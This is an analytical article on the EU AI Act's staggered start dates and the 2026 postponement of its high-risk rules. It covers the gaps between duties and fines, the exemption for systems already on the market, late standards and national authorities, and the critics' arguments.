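| Rules | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 | Start under the 2024 law |
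|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 24 months | 36 months | 6 months | 2 February 2025 |
| Authorities and notified bodies | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months | 2 August 2025 |
| Penalties, except fines on model providers | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI | no rules | 36 months | 12 months | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 2 August 2026 |
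| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 2 August 2026 |
| Product-embedded high-risk systems | 24 months | 36 months | 36 months | 2 August 2027 |

The Council got its 12 months for authorities, but its 36 months only for product-embedded systems.

Staggering the start dates made the most difference to prohibited practices. If the general approach had become law on the same day as the real Act, its ban on social scoring would have started in August 2027, two and a half years later than the Act's ban did. A single period for everything made little sense, because a provider of a high-risk system needs time to test it, document it and set up risk management, while a firm that runs a banned system mostly just has to stop.

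### Duties without fines

In the Commission's and Council's drafts, the penalty rules started before most of the duties. Under the Council's text, the penalty rules and the duties of notified bodies both started after 12 months, so for the next 24 months authorities could have fined hardly anyone else.

The 2024 law has the opposite problem in two places, where duties applied before the fines for breaching them. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 but the penalties only from 2 August 2025, so for six months a firm that ignored the prohibitions risked no fine under the Act. For providers of general-purpose models, the gap lasted a year. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the negotiators excluded Article 101, which lets the Commission fine these providers, from the provisions that applied from that date. It took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026.

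### Systems already on the market

The start date also determines which systems the high-risk rules cover. Article 83(2) of the general approach would have applied the regulation to a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design or intended purpose later changed significantly. Article 111(2) of the final law has a similar rule but mentions only changes in design.

A later start date therefore exempts more systems, and the exemption can be permanent. Suppose a firm launches a credit-scoring system in March 2027. Under the 2024 law, it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first day, but under the amended law it has to meet them only if it significantly changes the system's design.

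According to recital 39 of the Council of the EU's adopted text of 2026, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the units already sold. A manufacturer that sells one lift with an AI safety component in July 2028 can keep selling that model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. The exemption will probably be worth less to software firms, since they update their products often and have to judge each time whether a change is significant.

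The amendment also changed the cut-off for exempting high-risk systems already on the market. The 2024 law exempted both kinds if they were on the market before 2 August 2026, even though the rules for product-embedded systems started a year later. The cut-off is now the date the high-risk rules start to apply. There are two such dates, presumably one for each kind of system. If so, the rules for product-embedded systems start 12 months later than planned, but the cut-off for their exemption is 24 months later.

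Some older systems have to comply anyway:

- Prohibited practices are illegal however old the system is.
- Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The general approach had no such deadline. The 2026 amendment kept the date, so the time between the start of the rules and this deadline has shrunk from 48 months to 32 for stand-alone systems.
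- Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

### The new dates of 2026

In November 2025, less than nine months before the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them. The explanatory memorandum, which the Council of the EU circulated to governments, describes this as linking the timeline to "the availability of standards or other support tools".

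Once the Commission decided that firms had adequate support for compliance, the rules would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for product-embedded ones. Without a decision in time, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A decision would therefore have led to an earlier start only if it came before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems or before 2 August 2027 for product-embedded ones.

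The Council and Parliament both rejected this trigger and made the latest possible start dates fixed, as Niestadt noted in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shortly before Parliament's plenary vote. *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (Inside Privacy, 2026) attributes the choice to a shared concern that firms would not know when the rules would take effect. With a trigger, a firm might have had only six months' notice. But with fixed dates, the rules could no longer start early if the standards were ready sooner than expected.

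The new dates fall about 40 and 48 months after 1 August 2024. The 36 months the Council originally asked for in 2022 would have ended in August 2027, so firms now have four more months for stand-alone systems and an extra year for product-embedded ones.

With the main dates settled, the institutions argued about smaller ones. The Council of the EU's note of 17 April 2026 compares their positions.

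| Subject | Council mandate | Parliament mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 December 2027 | earlier than the Council's date | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 February 2027 | no separate date for its ban on sexual deepfakes | 2 December 2026 |

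Parliament wanted sandboxes to open well before the high-risk rules applied, since firms would use them to prepare. On the Council's date, a sandbox could have opened on the day its users had to comply. The final date is a modest gain for Parliament, as it gives providers of stand-alone systems four months between the sandbox deadline and the start of the rules, and providers of product-embedded systems a year. The 2024 law had also left no gap for stand-alone systems, setting both the sandbox deadline and the start of the rules at 2 August 2026.

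The Council had kept the Commission's six-month grace period for marking, while Parliament wanted three months. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the press release on the final vote, says the agreed period is three months, but 2 August to 2 December is four months, and recital 38 also says four. Newer systems have no grace period.

A larger disagreement was over whether the AI Act's high-risk rules should apply directly to products. Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the sector's own legislation governs AI and most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The presidency told governments in its April note that this would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", and that the proposal had no support in the Council. The final law moves only machinery. The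 Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date that makers of factory robots would have faced under the AI Act.

### Missing standards, missing authorities

Recital 40 of the amending law justifies the postponement by citing late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to it appears in the Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without a standard, a firm has to work out for itself what the requirements involve, such as what counts as adequate human oversight of a hiring tool, and convince an authority that it got this right.

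The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The Council had once wanted to exempt microenterprises from the quality management duty. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers to a code of practice, which does not give them the same legal presumption.

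But the Act can apply without standards. As Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, they are voluntary, and firms can show compliance in other ways. The law does need authorities to enforce it, so Caroli considers the member states' delays the more important cause.

The Council's members asked in 2022 for 12 months to set up their authorities, and the 2024 law gave them until 2 August 2025. More than three months after that date, the Commission still listed delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies among the main obstacles. A longer period seems unlikely to have helped much, since governments missed the deadline they had chosen.

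The shortage of assessors may also outlast the postponement. According to recital 18, notified bodies approved under the product laws may assess high-risk AI systems under certain conditions for 18 months after the amendment enters into force. This period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for product-embedded systems start. To continue after that, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act from national authorities.

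### Was the postponement justified?

The Council argues in its press release that the amendment provides "greater legal certainty" and more consistent application across the EU. Certainty is a good reason to prefer fixed dates to the Commission's trigger, but it does not explain why the dates had to move, since 2 August 2026 was also fixed.

Recital 40 gives a better reason for the delay, which is cost. A firm that builds its compliance system before the standards exist may have to rebuild it afterwards. Large companies can pay lawyers and consultants to interpret the legal text, while a firm with 20 employees will probably rely on the standard. By this reasoning, the delay helps small firms more than some of the measures designed for them. How much the delay saves is unclear. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for its whole proposal and made no impact assessment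 because it considered the amendments technical.

Critics have attacked the postponement for opposite reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, objects that the EU reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. The organisations would have preferred guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards.

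In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the legislators should have changed its substance. Raposo argues that a provider may still be waiting for a standard when the new date arrives. Raposo counts the delay as 17 months, though August 2026 to December 2027 is 16. Standards meant to work for both hospitals and police forces may also suit neither.

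Raposo is right that setting a later date does not get the standards written, but the amendment changed more than dates. It lets assessment bodies make a single application for approval under the AI Act and the product laws, and it requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules. The extra time will have been useful if most standards are ready by the end of 2027; otherwise, firms will face the same problem again. The Commission's duty to have support ready "in due time" appears only in a recital.

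The objection about lost protection is harder to answer because of Article 111(2). For 16 months, people assessed for jobs or loans by stand-alone systems go without the Act's high-risk safeguards, although data protection and discrimination law still protect them. Under that article, many systems launched in those months will then stay exempt. The legislators could have postponed the rules to give firms the time they needed to prepare, but kept 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, so that anything launched during the delay would have had to comply once the rules began.

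### What applies in December 2026

Apart from the high-risk rules, most of the Act now applies. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the new ones on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. Firms can be fined for breaching the new prohibitions from the first day, because the penalty rules were already in place. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The transparency duties also started in August 2026, and providers of older generative systems have also had to mark their output since 2 December 2026.

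A recruitment agency, for instance, may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If the agency uses a chatbot to talk to applicants, the chatbot's provider must have designed it so that applicants are told they are dealing with AI. The software that ranks applicants' CVs does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027. If it is on the market before then and its design stays the same, it might never have to meet them.
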